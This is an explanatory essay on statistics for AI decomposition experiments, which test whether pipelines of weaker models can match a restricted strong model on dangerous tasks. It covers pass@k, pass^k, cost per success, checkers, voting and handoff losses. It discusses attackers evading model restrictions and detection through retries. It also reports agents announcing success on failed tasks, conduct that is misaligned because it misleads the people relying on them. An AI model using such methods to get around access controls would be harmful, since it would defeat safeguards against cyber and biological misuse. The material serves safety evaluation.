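# Measuring success in AI decomposition experiments: one success, reliable success or cost per success

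## What does a decomposition experiment test, and what could count as success?

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, usually one model at a time. A tester gives the model a task related to, say, cyberattacks or biological weapons and records whether it succeeds. A decomposition experiment tests whether several weaker models, each working on part of a task, can together match a single stronger model on the whole task. The pipeline is the system under test, which includes the weaker models, the division of the task, and any software or people that join the parts. The strong baseline is the stronger model, which attempts the task undivided. A stage is one part of the divided task, and an attempt is one complete run at the whole task, which ends when it succeeds, fails or uses up the budget.

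*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) illustrates this with a harmless task, editing 3D scenes. A user types a request in ordinary English, and the system has to identify the objects, the operation to apply and the values to use. Gowda tested nine models, from one with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to commercial frontier models. When each model had to do the whole job, the smallest picked the right objects in 5% of cases and the best frontier model in 68%. Gowda then moved that stage, and most of the choice of operation, into ordinary software that looks up the answer before it calls the model. The smallest model's system then picked the right objects 91% of the time, the same rate as seven of the other eight. Its overall score rose from 27% to 85%, while the best frontier model's rose from 89% to 90%.

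The tiny model drew closer to the frontier one because software took over picking the objects, not because the model got better at it. The software could do this only because a person had named the objects in the scene beforehand. Size still mattered on the one stage that Gowda left wholly to the models, naming an unlabelled shape, where the smallest model scored 67% and two of the frontier models scored 100%. The test set is small (88 requests, nine of them about naming shapes) and covers a single domain, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, whoever or whatever divides the task does part of the work, and crediting the whole result to the weaker models overstates what they can do.

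### The divider, the checker, the baseline and the budget

The divider can be a person, a program or another model. If an expert draws up the stages, a good result shows only that weaker models can do the task with an expert's help. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) tested the two roles separately, using three sizes of one model family as dividers and executors in all nine pairings. A larger executor helped much more than a larger divider. This is some evidence against the worry that the divider is really solving the task, though every divider tested was a fairly small model, and Gowda's result suggests that a human engineer can contribute a lot more. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small models had recovered much of a restricted model's analysis of software flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* raised a similar issue, objecting that this did not show a cheap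 model finding such flaws in a large codebase unaided.

The checker is whatever distinguishes successful outputs from failed ones, which can be a test, a program, a model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls it a grader, gives the example of an agent that announces a flight booking. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran AI agents on business chores such as refunds and booking changes, and compared the final state of the records with what each task required. Of 79,853 failed attempts, 85% ended with a tidy closing message. Two thirds had also changed some record and shown no error at the last step. A checker that looked only at those signs would have accepted most of these failures as successes, which are called false positives.

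An experimenter's checker often relies on an answer key. Someone using the pipeline on a real problem would have no key and would need another way to tell the good output from the bad, so experimenters should state whether the checker is part of the pipeline or only used for scoring.

For a fair comparison, the strong baseline also needs the same tools and budget as the pipeline. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reviews published comparisons between single agents and teams of agents. The single agent matches or beats the team when the material is short and both sides may use the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and for which providers charge). The team can come out ahead when there is a lot of material and the task splits well. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success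 rate by about the same amount. An experiment that lets the pipeline use ten times as many tokens as the strong baseline is therefore largely a comparison of budgets.

### Why it matters for restricting models

A developer can limit a dangerous capability by restricting access to the model that has it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Such a restriction protects less if people without access can get the same capability by combining weaker, easier-to-get models in a pipeline.

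A restriction would still have some value if the pipeline that gets around it worked only one time in fifty, cost a hundred times as much, or needed a specialist to set it up. A yes-or-no result from the experiment would not show how much.

Two papers give general reasons to take the possibility seriously. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that most safety methods assume one powerful system, while a group of weaker agents might have abilities that no member has. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model of capabilities, that two systems can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. Decomposition experiments are a way to find out how often this happens with actual AI models, on tasks that people worry about.

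A working pipeline proves that the task can be done by decomposition, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different division, a better checker or a larger budget might have worked. Reports of negative results therefore need to describe how hard the experimenters tried.

Whether weaker models suffice on their own is a different question from whether someone can combine a weak model with a strong one that has safeguards, though people often confuse the two. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) studied the second question in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* and found that such combinations can do more than either model alone. Their finding is relevant to how well safeguards work once the public has access to a strong model. It doesn't show that weaker models could succeed without the strong one, which only an experiment that keeps the strong model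 out of the pipeline can test.

### What "the pipeline can do it" might mean

Suppose a cook's soufflés rise about half the time. If she needs one for a cookbook photograph, she can bake ten and photograph one that rises. If she owes a soufflé to each of ten dinner guests, all ten must rise, which will almost never happen. If she sells soufflés from a stall, she cares how much she spends on ingredients, including those in the collapsed soufflés, for each one she can sell. Her skill is the same in all three cases, but it is good enough for the photograph, far from good enough for the dinner, and good enough for the stall only if the ingredients are cheap enough.

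AI evaluations have a name for each of these measures. The chance that a single attempt succeeds (the cook's "half the time") is the per-attempt success rate, or pass@1. For the photograph, the measure is the any-success rate, or pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the dinner, it is the all-success rate, or pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Anthropic advises developers to use pass@k for products where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency. For the stall, the measure is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for this measure in cyber evaluations, which Irregular runs as a business.

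These measures can give different answers about which of two systems is better. Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, which is enough to compute all of the measures. They tested single models rather than pipelines, but two of the models can stand in for the weaker and stronger sides of the comparison. The weaker is Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, and the stronger is Claude Opus 5, a commercial model that had the highest per-attempt success rate of the 18.

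| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 51.7% | 66.5% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | 453 of 507 | 401 of 507 |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 of 507 | 241 of 507 |
| Estimated cost per success | $0.177 | $0.475 |

Whether the weaker model can match the stronger one, Opus 5, depends on how success is measured. The weaker model solved more of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (89% against 79%), but Opus 5 solved more than six times as many tasks on every attempt. Li and colleagues put the all-success rate at 10.9% for the weaker model and 47.5% for Opus 5. The 10.9% is higher than a plain count of 38 tasks would give because their estimate allows some credit for a task that a model solved in, say, 19 attempts of 20. The weaker model also costs less, at a little over a third of the price per success, although the dollar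 figures are estimates from one day's list prices and cover only the use of the model.

The per-attempt rate alone does not show how consistently a model solves each task. In the same data, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same per-attempt rate, 58% and 57%, but Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt and 147 on none, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 on every attempt and only 31 on none. Astra is therefore more reliable on the tasks it can do, while Kimi-K3 is more likely to solve a randomly picked task at least once over repeated attempts.

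A decomposed pipeline can also be more consistent than a stronger model doing the whole task. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into small programs of simple tests for a model to apply. With the work divided this way, two cheaper models reached accuracy comparable to that of stronger ones. On the task where *SCOPE* measured stability, those two models changed their answer at least once in five runs on only 5–7% of the samples, compared with 26% and 37% for two frontier models working on the undivided task. A system can be consistent and still give the same wrong answer five times, but these results show that the all-success rate won't automatically favour the strong baseline.

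### One success needed, many tries allowed

Biological attacks and autonomous cyber campaigns point to different measures of success. A single success may be catastrophic in a biological attack, so a pipeline that nearly always fails is still alarming if one of its outputs works. An autonomous cyber campaign is a series of linked operations that AI agents carry out over time, against one target or many, with little human direction. One early success may be worth very little, because the campaign has to keep working, or at least keep covering its costs. The obvious choice is the any-success rate for biology, and the all-success rate or the cost per success for cyber.

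An attacker who needs only one success does not necessarily get many tries. The number of successes needed depends on the harm in question, while the number of tries depends on time, money, materials, the risk of detection and how a failure affects the next attempt. For example, a cook may need only one risen soufflé for a photograph, and half of her soufflés rise. If she has eggs for only one, her chance of success is a half, and the any-success rate over ten attempts does not apply to her. If she has eggs for ten, she still has to be able to tell which one rose.

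Irregular makes this distinction within cyber itself. When an attacker targets many systems, a failed attempt can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open, which is less true of physical attacks, so the attacker can pay to try again. Against one closely watched target, a failure can alert the defenders or permanently close the way in, so a very high chance of success within a few attempts matters more. A biological attacker might likewise be able to question a model as often as they like but get very few physical attempts. A high any-success rate on written answers is therefore weak evidence of whether someone with one physical attempt would succeed, however much harm that attempt could do.

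## How are the chances of one success, or of success every time, calculated?

Suppose, as a running example with invented numbers, that a pipeline succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task (p = 0.05) and the strong baseline succeeds in 60% (p = 0.60). Suppose also that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next.

The easiest way to get the any-success rate is to start from the chance of total failure. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The rest is the chance of at least one success:

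pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the all-success rate, p is simply multiplied by itself once for each attempt:

pass^k = p^k

The probability that all fifty pipeline attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the pipeline has a 92% chance of at least one success. The strong baseline is almost certain to succeed at least once in fifty attempts. The pipeline's chance of succeeding five times out of five is 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million, while the baseline's is 7.8%.

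| Attempts (k) | Any success, pipeline | Any success, baseline | All succeed, pipeline | All succeed, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 23% | 99% | 0.00003% | 7.8% |
| 18 | 60% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

On the any-success rate, 18 pipeline attempts are about as likely to produce at least one success as one attempt by the strong baseline. With more attempts each, the pipeline's rate keeps rising, while the baseline's is already near 100%. With a large enough k, any pipeline with p above zero will appear to match the baseline. On the all-success rate, the ratio between the two grows with more attempts. The baseline is 12 times as likely to succeed once, but about 250,000 times as likely to succeed five times in a row. Even the baseline is hardly reliable, though, since a system needs a p of 87% to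 have an even chance of five successes in a row, and 98.6% for fifty.

### Estimating the rates from test runs

In practice nobody knows p, so a tester runs the system n times and counts c successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a biased estimate of pass@k.

A small example shows the bias. A system that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of at least one success in two attempts. A tester who runs it twice will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Putting c/n into the formula gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% respectively, which average 62.5%, so the estimate is too low on average. The estimated chance of succeeding both times is too high, averaging 37.5% when the true figure is 25%.

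Chen and colleagues avoided this by counting selections of runs. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimate is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

They used it on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with 200 programs per problem and k up to 100. Three years later, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wanted to know whether a customer-service agent would handle the same request correctly every time. They introduced pass^k, which they estimated by counting the selections that contain only successes:

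pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If the pipeline succeeds once in 20 runs, five of those runs chosen at random will include the success a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 25%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because all five chosen runs would have to be successes and there is only one.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the pass@k estimate is sound only if the runs are independent and n is reasonably large compared with k. With 50 runs and k = 50, the estimate for a task is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did, so it gives very little information about p. The paper also criticises treating the test cases for a single program as separate attempts. Counting the stages of one pipeline run as separate attempts would be the same mistake.

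### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formulas apply to one task, but most published success rates are averages over many. An average of 5% over 20 tasks could mean that the pipeline succeeds 5% of the time on each task, or that it always succeeds on one and never on the other 19. With 50 attempts per task, it would solve about 92% of the tasks at least once in the first case and still only 5% in the second. The average chance of succeeding on five attempts out of five would be 0.00003% in the first case and 5% in the second.

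Real success rates vary widely from problem to problem. Chen and colleagues printed three example problems that Codex solved 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time, an average of 36%. Putting 36% into the formulas gives a prediction that five attempts will solve 89% of such problems at least once and 0.6% of them every time. Calculating each problem separately and then averaging the results gives 54% and 20%.

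*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success rates vary between tasks, the simple formulas always overstate the any-success rate and understate the all-success rate. The any-success rate is lower than the formula predicts because extra attempts add little on tasks that the system solves anyway or almost never solves. The all-success rate is higher than predicted because the system keeps succeeding on the easy tasks.

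In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 real software repairs. The table shows the size of the error by comparing the measured rates for two of the agents with the rates the formulas predict from the average.

| Agent | Average success rate | Any success in 5: predicted | Any success in 5: measured | All 5 succeed: predicted | All 5 succeed: measured |
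|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 88% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 99% | 76.2% | 10% | 49.1% |

Newer models show the same pattern. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight attempts at each of 45 accounting tasks. The model succeeded in 69% of attempts. At that rate, the formula predicts that it would succeed all eight times on 5% of tasks, but it did so on 44%.

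A tester can spot the problem by counting how many tasks the system never solves and how many it always solves. *Bank-World* (2026) reports these counts for 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. One model never fully completed five tasks and completed eight others every time. If every task had the same success rate, the model would be very unlikely to fail several tasks every time and complete several others every time.

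The best-known evidence that weak models can catch up by trying more often comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, made up to 250 attempts at each of a set of software repairs. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% that the best system then available solved in one attempt. This compares the weaker model's any-success rate with the stronger system's per-attempt rate, and the stronger system might also have solved more with 250 attempts. On a set of programming-contest problems, Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. The relative gain is very large, but the simple formula would have predicted 86%.

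Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why the average improves so slowly. Using Brown and colleagues' data on 128 maths problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. The average failure rate falls only as a power law, which is much slower, because a few problems with tiny success rates account for a growing share of the remaining failures. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts then leave 10% of problems unsolved, and it takes 99 to reach 1%. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the chance that every attempt fails drops below 1% after seven attempts.

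Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a curve to the spread of success rates and used it to forecast how the average would improve. In tests on synthetic data, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extending the average directly. It could help testers who can't run a pipeline thousands of times, although the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve near zero, where they have the least data.

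In a decomposition experiment, an average over many tasks can measure how widely the pipeline works. But the chance that it succeeds at one particular dangerous task if someone keeps trying depends on p for that task, which can't be worked out from the average.

### Attempts that share a flaw

Even on a single task, attempts may not be independent. Suppose the experimenter divides the task once and reuses that division in every attempt. The division has a 10% chance of being sound, in which case each attempt succeeds half the time. Otherwise it leaves out something essential and every attempt fails. Before anyone knows whether the division is sound, an attempt has a 5% chance of success, as in the running example. But 50 attempts have only a 10% chance of producing at least one success, because nine times out of ten they all fail. If the experimenter divided the task afresh for each attempt,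 that chance would be 92%. With the shared division, the chance of five successes in five attempts is about 0.3%, which is 10,000 times higher than with independent attempts.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough way to discount attempts that resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together), then k attempts are worth about

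k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example of the shared division, ρ is 0.47, so 50 attempts are worth about two. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, take the same formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in one household giving similar answers. They show that it is exact for how precisely a tester has measured an average success rate. It is less suitable for predicting the any-success rate, since the formula never goes above 1/ρ however many attempts there are, while the any-success rate can keep rising.

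Bay and Yearick also found that attempts at the same problem were close to independent once they accounted for its difficulty. This suggests that when a tester runs one fixed model repeatedly from scratch, differences in difficulty between tasks are usually a bigger problem than dependence between attempts. I would not assume the same for pipelines, where attempts can share a division of the task or reuse saved work from an earlier stage.

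 A tester should therefore share between attempts only what a real operator would share.

A flaw that affects every possible attempt makes p zero, so no number of retries will help. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia family of small models 10,000 attempts at each programming-contest problem, and the models solved none. Limits on each attempt can also make p zero. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so if it may search only once per attempt, retries can't make up for the missing second search.

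Switching to a different model between attempts helps less than it would if models failed independently. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding models chains of 20 requests and recorded where each model first failed. When two models both failed on a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been unrelated. Some of this overlap presumably comes from requests that are hard for any model, but it makes switching less useful whatever the cause. Every model failed its first attempt on 44 of the chains, and 19 of those were still unsolved after each model had made eight attempts.

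Variety between attempts is useful when one success is enough. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for at least one success in 100 attempts. An experiment that uses one temperature throughout may therefore understate the pipeline's performance on one of the measures.

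### Attempts that can end the series

In the calculations so far, a failed attempt has no effect beyond using up that attempt. This is reasonable for the setting that pass@k comes from, where, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, someone testing generated programs can run each one in isolation and see whether any of them passes. Outside a test, one failure can rule out further attempts, for example when the target is closely watched.

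Suppose that each try succeeds with chance p, ends the series with chance d, and otherwise leaves the operator free to try again under the same conditions. Let S be the chance of ever succeeding. The first try succeeds with chance p. With chance 1 − p − d it settles nothing, and the operator is back at the start, with the same chance S as before. So:

S = p + (1 − p − d) × S

which gives

S = p / (p + d)

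If each try has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1) and a 30% chance of a stop (d = 0.3), the chance of ever succeeding is 0.1/0.4, or 25%, even with no limit on the number of tries. This is because the tries end only with a success or a stop, and a stop is three times as likely. Without the risk of a stop, ten tries would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 50 tries more than 99%.

If the operator plans at most k tries, the chance of success is p/(p + d) multiplied by 1 − (1 − p − d)^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same formula for the steps an agent takes within one run. In the example, five tries give a 23% chance of success, so further tries can add only two percentage points in total.

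A risk of being stopped can cancel much of the pipeline's gain from retries. The table shows the formula's results for the running example, with no limit on the number of tries.

| Chance that a try ends the series (d) | Pipeline ever succeeds | Baseline ever succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 50% | 92% |
| 30% | 14% | 67% |

These figures assume that d is the same for both systems and stays constant. But a pipeline might fail more conspicuously than a strong model, and each failure might make the next one more likely to rule out further tries. To estimate d, testers would have to record the type of each failure and whether it would have prevented another try outside the test.

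### How much can a few runs show?

Running a whole pipeline can be slow and expensive, so experimenters may have only a handful of attempts. Suppose the pipeline succeeds once in eight runs. The obvious estimate of p is 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 53%. A success rate of 0.3% would produce one or more successes in eight runs only 2.5% of the time, and a rate of 53% would produce one or none only 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result. The any-success rate over 50 attempts could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to almost 100%.

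Testing more tasks helps only if the question is about a class of tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) distinguish the uncertainty due to having few runs from that due to having few tasks. In their example, three quarters of the tasks in a population have a success rate of 20% and the rest 80%. By their formula, testing 25 such tasks once each gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Eight runs each would reduce it to 5.9 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 5.2, because the 25 tasks might be unusually easy or hard. If the tasks resemble one another, as when several use the same application, the real uncertainty is larger.

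Experiments with no successes are easy to overinterpret. If the true rate is p, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so zero successes in n runs rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. After 20 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The pipeline in the running example would fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time. An experimenter who stopped there might report that the pipeline can't do the task, even though 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success.

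The same problem affects claims that one system can do something another can't. Zhai and colleagues compared an agent before and after further training, with 64 runs per question. On 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the trained agent solved five that the original never solved, which they count as new capability. But 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%, so the original agent might occasionally answer some of the five.

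To rule out a worrying any-success rate, a tester has to make many more attempts than the attacker would. If the attacker can make k independent attempts, showing with 95% confidence that their chance of at least one success is below one half takes about 4.3 × k test runs, all of them failures. For an attacker with 50 attempts, that is 217 failed runs. Showing that the chance is below 10% would take more than 1,400.

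## What does splitting a task among weaker models do to its reliability?

When a task is split into stages, each stage has its own success rate. Suppose a task has five stages, all of which must succeed, and a weaker model succeeds at each stage half the time, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance that one attempt succeeds is then 0.5^5, or one in 32. If mistakes show up only in the finished result, every attempt has to go through all five stages, so one success takes 32 attempts on average, or 160 stage runs.

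If the operator has a perfect checker after each stage and can repeat the stage until its output passes, each stage takes two runs on average, so the whole task takes ten. With a limit of 20 stage runs, the chance of finishing is 99.4%. Without the checkers, 20 stage runs are enough for four attempts at the whole task, which give only a 12% chance of a success.

The gap is much wider if the operator needs success every time. With stage checkers and 20 stage runs per task, the operator would complete all five of five tasks 97% of the time. With one unchecked attempt at each task, the chance is about one in 34 million. A checker can therefore turn occasional success into reliable success without a more capable model.

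A strong baseline gains much less from the same checkers. A baseline that succeeds at the whole task 60% of the time has a success rate of about 90% per stage if the stages are equally hard. Without checkers, the pipeline needs about 19 times as many attempts per success as this baseline. When both have a checker after every stage, the pipeline needs less than twice as many stage runs per success (10 against 5.5). Stage checkers can therefore make very different models look similar, and giving them only to the pipeline biases the comparison further in its favor.

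Retries work this well only if the operator can keep the stages already finished. If each stage succeeds half the time, completing all five then takes ten stage attempts on average, compared with 62 if any failure sends the operator back to the start.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much this matters when success at each stage is rare. Write q for the success rate of a stage, s for the number of stages and B for the number of stage runs the operator can afford. The chance of finishing is then approximately:

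B × q^s, if a failure erases all progress

(B × q)^s / s!, if a failure erases none

If failures erase progress, the s successes must come in consecutive runs, which can start at only about B points. Otherwise, the successes can fall anywhere among the B runs. For four stages that each succeed once in a thousand runs, and a budget of 100 stage runs, the chance of completing all four is about one in ten billion if failures erase progress and four in a million if they don't.

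### Voting in place of a checker

Often no checker exists for a stage, but the operator can run the stage several times and keep the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work by other researchers, leading reasoning models that tackled the whole puzzle alone usually managed five or six disks and almost never more.

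Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each call received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because both problems tended to occur alongside confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

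The arithmetic of voting is simple if the right answer competes with just one wrong answer. If each vote is right with probability q, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by v votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^v)

At q = 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion, so a million moves will almost certainly all be right. At 99%, it picks the wrong move about once in a million, so the chance of finishing the puzzle is roughly one in three. At 50%, voting doesn't improve accuracy, however large the lead, and at 40%, voting with a lead of three lowers accuracy to 23%.

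Voting might do nothing for the five-stage task, where checkers helped so much, because a good output has to turn up more often than any particular wrong one, whereas with a checker it only has to turn up sometimes. Voting could still help at 50%, or even lower, if the wrong answers differ from each other and split the vote.

With voting, the lead an answer needs for a given chance of overall success rises with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost rises only a little faster than the number of moves. This depends on keeping each call short, because votes count together only if they match exactly. If each move is right 99% of the time, a call that covers 100 moves is entirely correct 37% of the time, and one that covers 1,000 moves is entirely correct about once in 23,000 calls. The cost therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

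Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by projected cost, not by accuracy alone. Of the commercial models they compared, o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors per move, but GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest way to finish the puzzle. The result is striking because a weak model with voting finished a puzzle that strong models had failed to finish alone.

The puzzle is a very favourable case, though. The prompt supplied the strategy, each move has one right answer, and the position of the disks is all the information the next call needs. The model was already right about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. Their result is good evidence that weaker models can follow a long procedure they are given,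 but little evidence about whether they can work one out.

Voting also works only if errors differ from run to run. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. Errors may repeat more often on other tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* considers a step that fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between runs. If that correlation comes from an occasional shared cause that gives every run the same result, no number of votes can bring the failure rate below about 0.7%. Even at that rate, a chain of 100 such steps would succeed only about half the time.

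### Checkers that accept bad outputs

Real checkers miss things, and extra retries can't fix that. If an operator repeats a stage until something passes, the output that passes may be a false positive. Suppose the checker accepts every good output and a share f of the bad ones. The chance that an accepted output is good is then:

q / (q + (1 − q) × f)

This is the highest reliability the stage can reach, and the limit for the whole task is the product of the limits for its stages. The table gives the whole-task limit for five stages with unlimited retries.

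| Stage outputs that are good | Checker misses no bad outputs | Misses 5% | Misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 78% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 16% | 0.6% |

A weaker model needs more runs and, unless the checker is perfect, also produces worse results, because more of the outputs being checked are bad. For the 50% model to match a strong baseline that succeeds 60% of the time in one attempt, the checker has to catch about 89% of bad outputs.

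Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short programming problems. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on one set and 50 on the other. They accepted programs that passed each problem's original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which of those were correct. Weaker models had higher rates of false positives, meaning incorrect programs that passed the original tests. For several of them, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

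Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are worthwhile if a false positive does harm. They scored a correct program as +1, an accepted but wrong one as −4, and no accepted program as 0. For all four models tested, the best limit was five tries or fewer, even with free computation. Easy problems are solved within the first few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was heavy enough, the best limit was zero.

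These figures depend on the checker. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, and for some model families the false positive rate rose much more slowly with extra tries. Stroebl and colleagues studied only coding, with tests written by people. They note that a proof checker in mathematics imposes no such ceiling because it doesn't accept wrong proofs.

The ceiling also holds only if the operator stops at the first output that passes. If they can run a cheap, decisive final test on many accepted outputs, false positives waste time but don't prevent success. The ceiling matters most when the final test is expensive, or when the operator has to act on an output without further testing.

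### Information lost between stages

When a task is split into stages, each stage works from what the previous one passes on. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* weighs the information lost at these handoffs against the mistakes that splitting avoids. A model that works through a long task alone tends to make more mistakes as its history grows, which the paper calls the attention tax. Using a fresh copy of the model for each stage avoids this, but the copy starts from a summary that may leave out something it needs, which the paper calls the handoff tax. Splitting improves reliability only if it avoids more mistakes than it causes.

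In the simplest version of the model, the material from each step raises the chance of error on every later step by a constant amount c, and each handoff reduces the chance of success by a fraction h. Handing over after every step is then more reliable than not handing over at all once the task is longer than about 2h/c steps. With c = 0.2%, that is about 20 steps if h = 2% and about 50 if h = 5%. Handing over less often can be more reliable still. The best length for a stage is about √(2h/c) steps, which is between four and five when h = 2%.

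The paper tests the idea on bookkeeping. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, kept a running balance through lists of 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions reversed or released an earlier one, identified only by its number. One system used a single conversation, while the other started a new conversation every five transactions, with a handover note of about 180 tokens. Each system was tested on 100 lists of each length. The final balance was right for 49% of the 20-transaction lists, 4% of the 50-transaction lists and 0% of the 100-transaction lists with the single conversation, compared with 64%, 18% and 10% with the split system.

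Both systems used the same model, so this shows that a small model can do better when the task is split than when it works alone. It doesn't show that small models can match a stronger one, which might lose accuracy more slowly as its history grows. Splitting was predicted to start helping at ten transactions, but the experiment doesn't confirm this because every list tested was longer.

Passing work on through notes reduced the chance of success by about 3.5% per handoff, although the uncertainty range includes no loss. The loss was larger with shorter notes (7.4%) and smaller with longer ones (1.5%). These losses compound across handoffs, just as success rates multiply across stages. With a 3.5% loss at each of the 19 handoffs in the longest list, the chance of success would be only about 50% even if the work within every stage were perfect. The million-move puzzle avoided this problem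 because the position of the disks gave the next model everything it needed. A chain that long needs the loss per handoff to be around one in a million.

Retrying a stage can't recover a fact that the handoff note omitted, since every retry starts from the same note. Checking the stage's output may not reveal the omission either, if the output is correct given what the note contained. An experimenter who sees good results at every stage but a poor overall result should examine the handoffs before attributing the failure to the models.

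### Stages that nobody knows how to separate

After the task was divided, all nine models in Gowda's 3D-editing results scored exactly 86% at choosing the operation, but software had taken over most of that stage and filled in 31 of 32 operations before it called the model. The identical scores are therefore weak evidence that a good division can make the choice of model almost irrelevant.

The models' scores also moved closer together after the change. Two of the frontier models had chosen the right operation every time before it, and afterwards they did so 86% of the time. The smallest model rose from 9%, partly because its answers became readable. Before the change, 51 of its 88 results contained no usable operation, and afterwards all of its results contained one.

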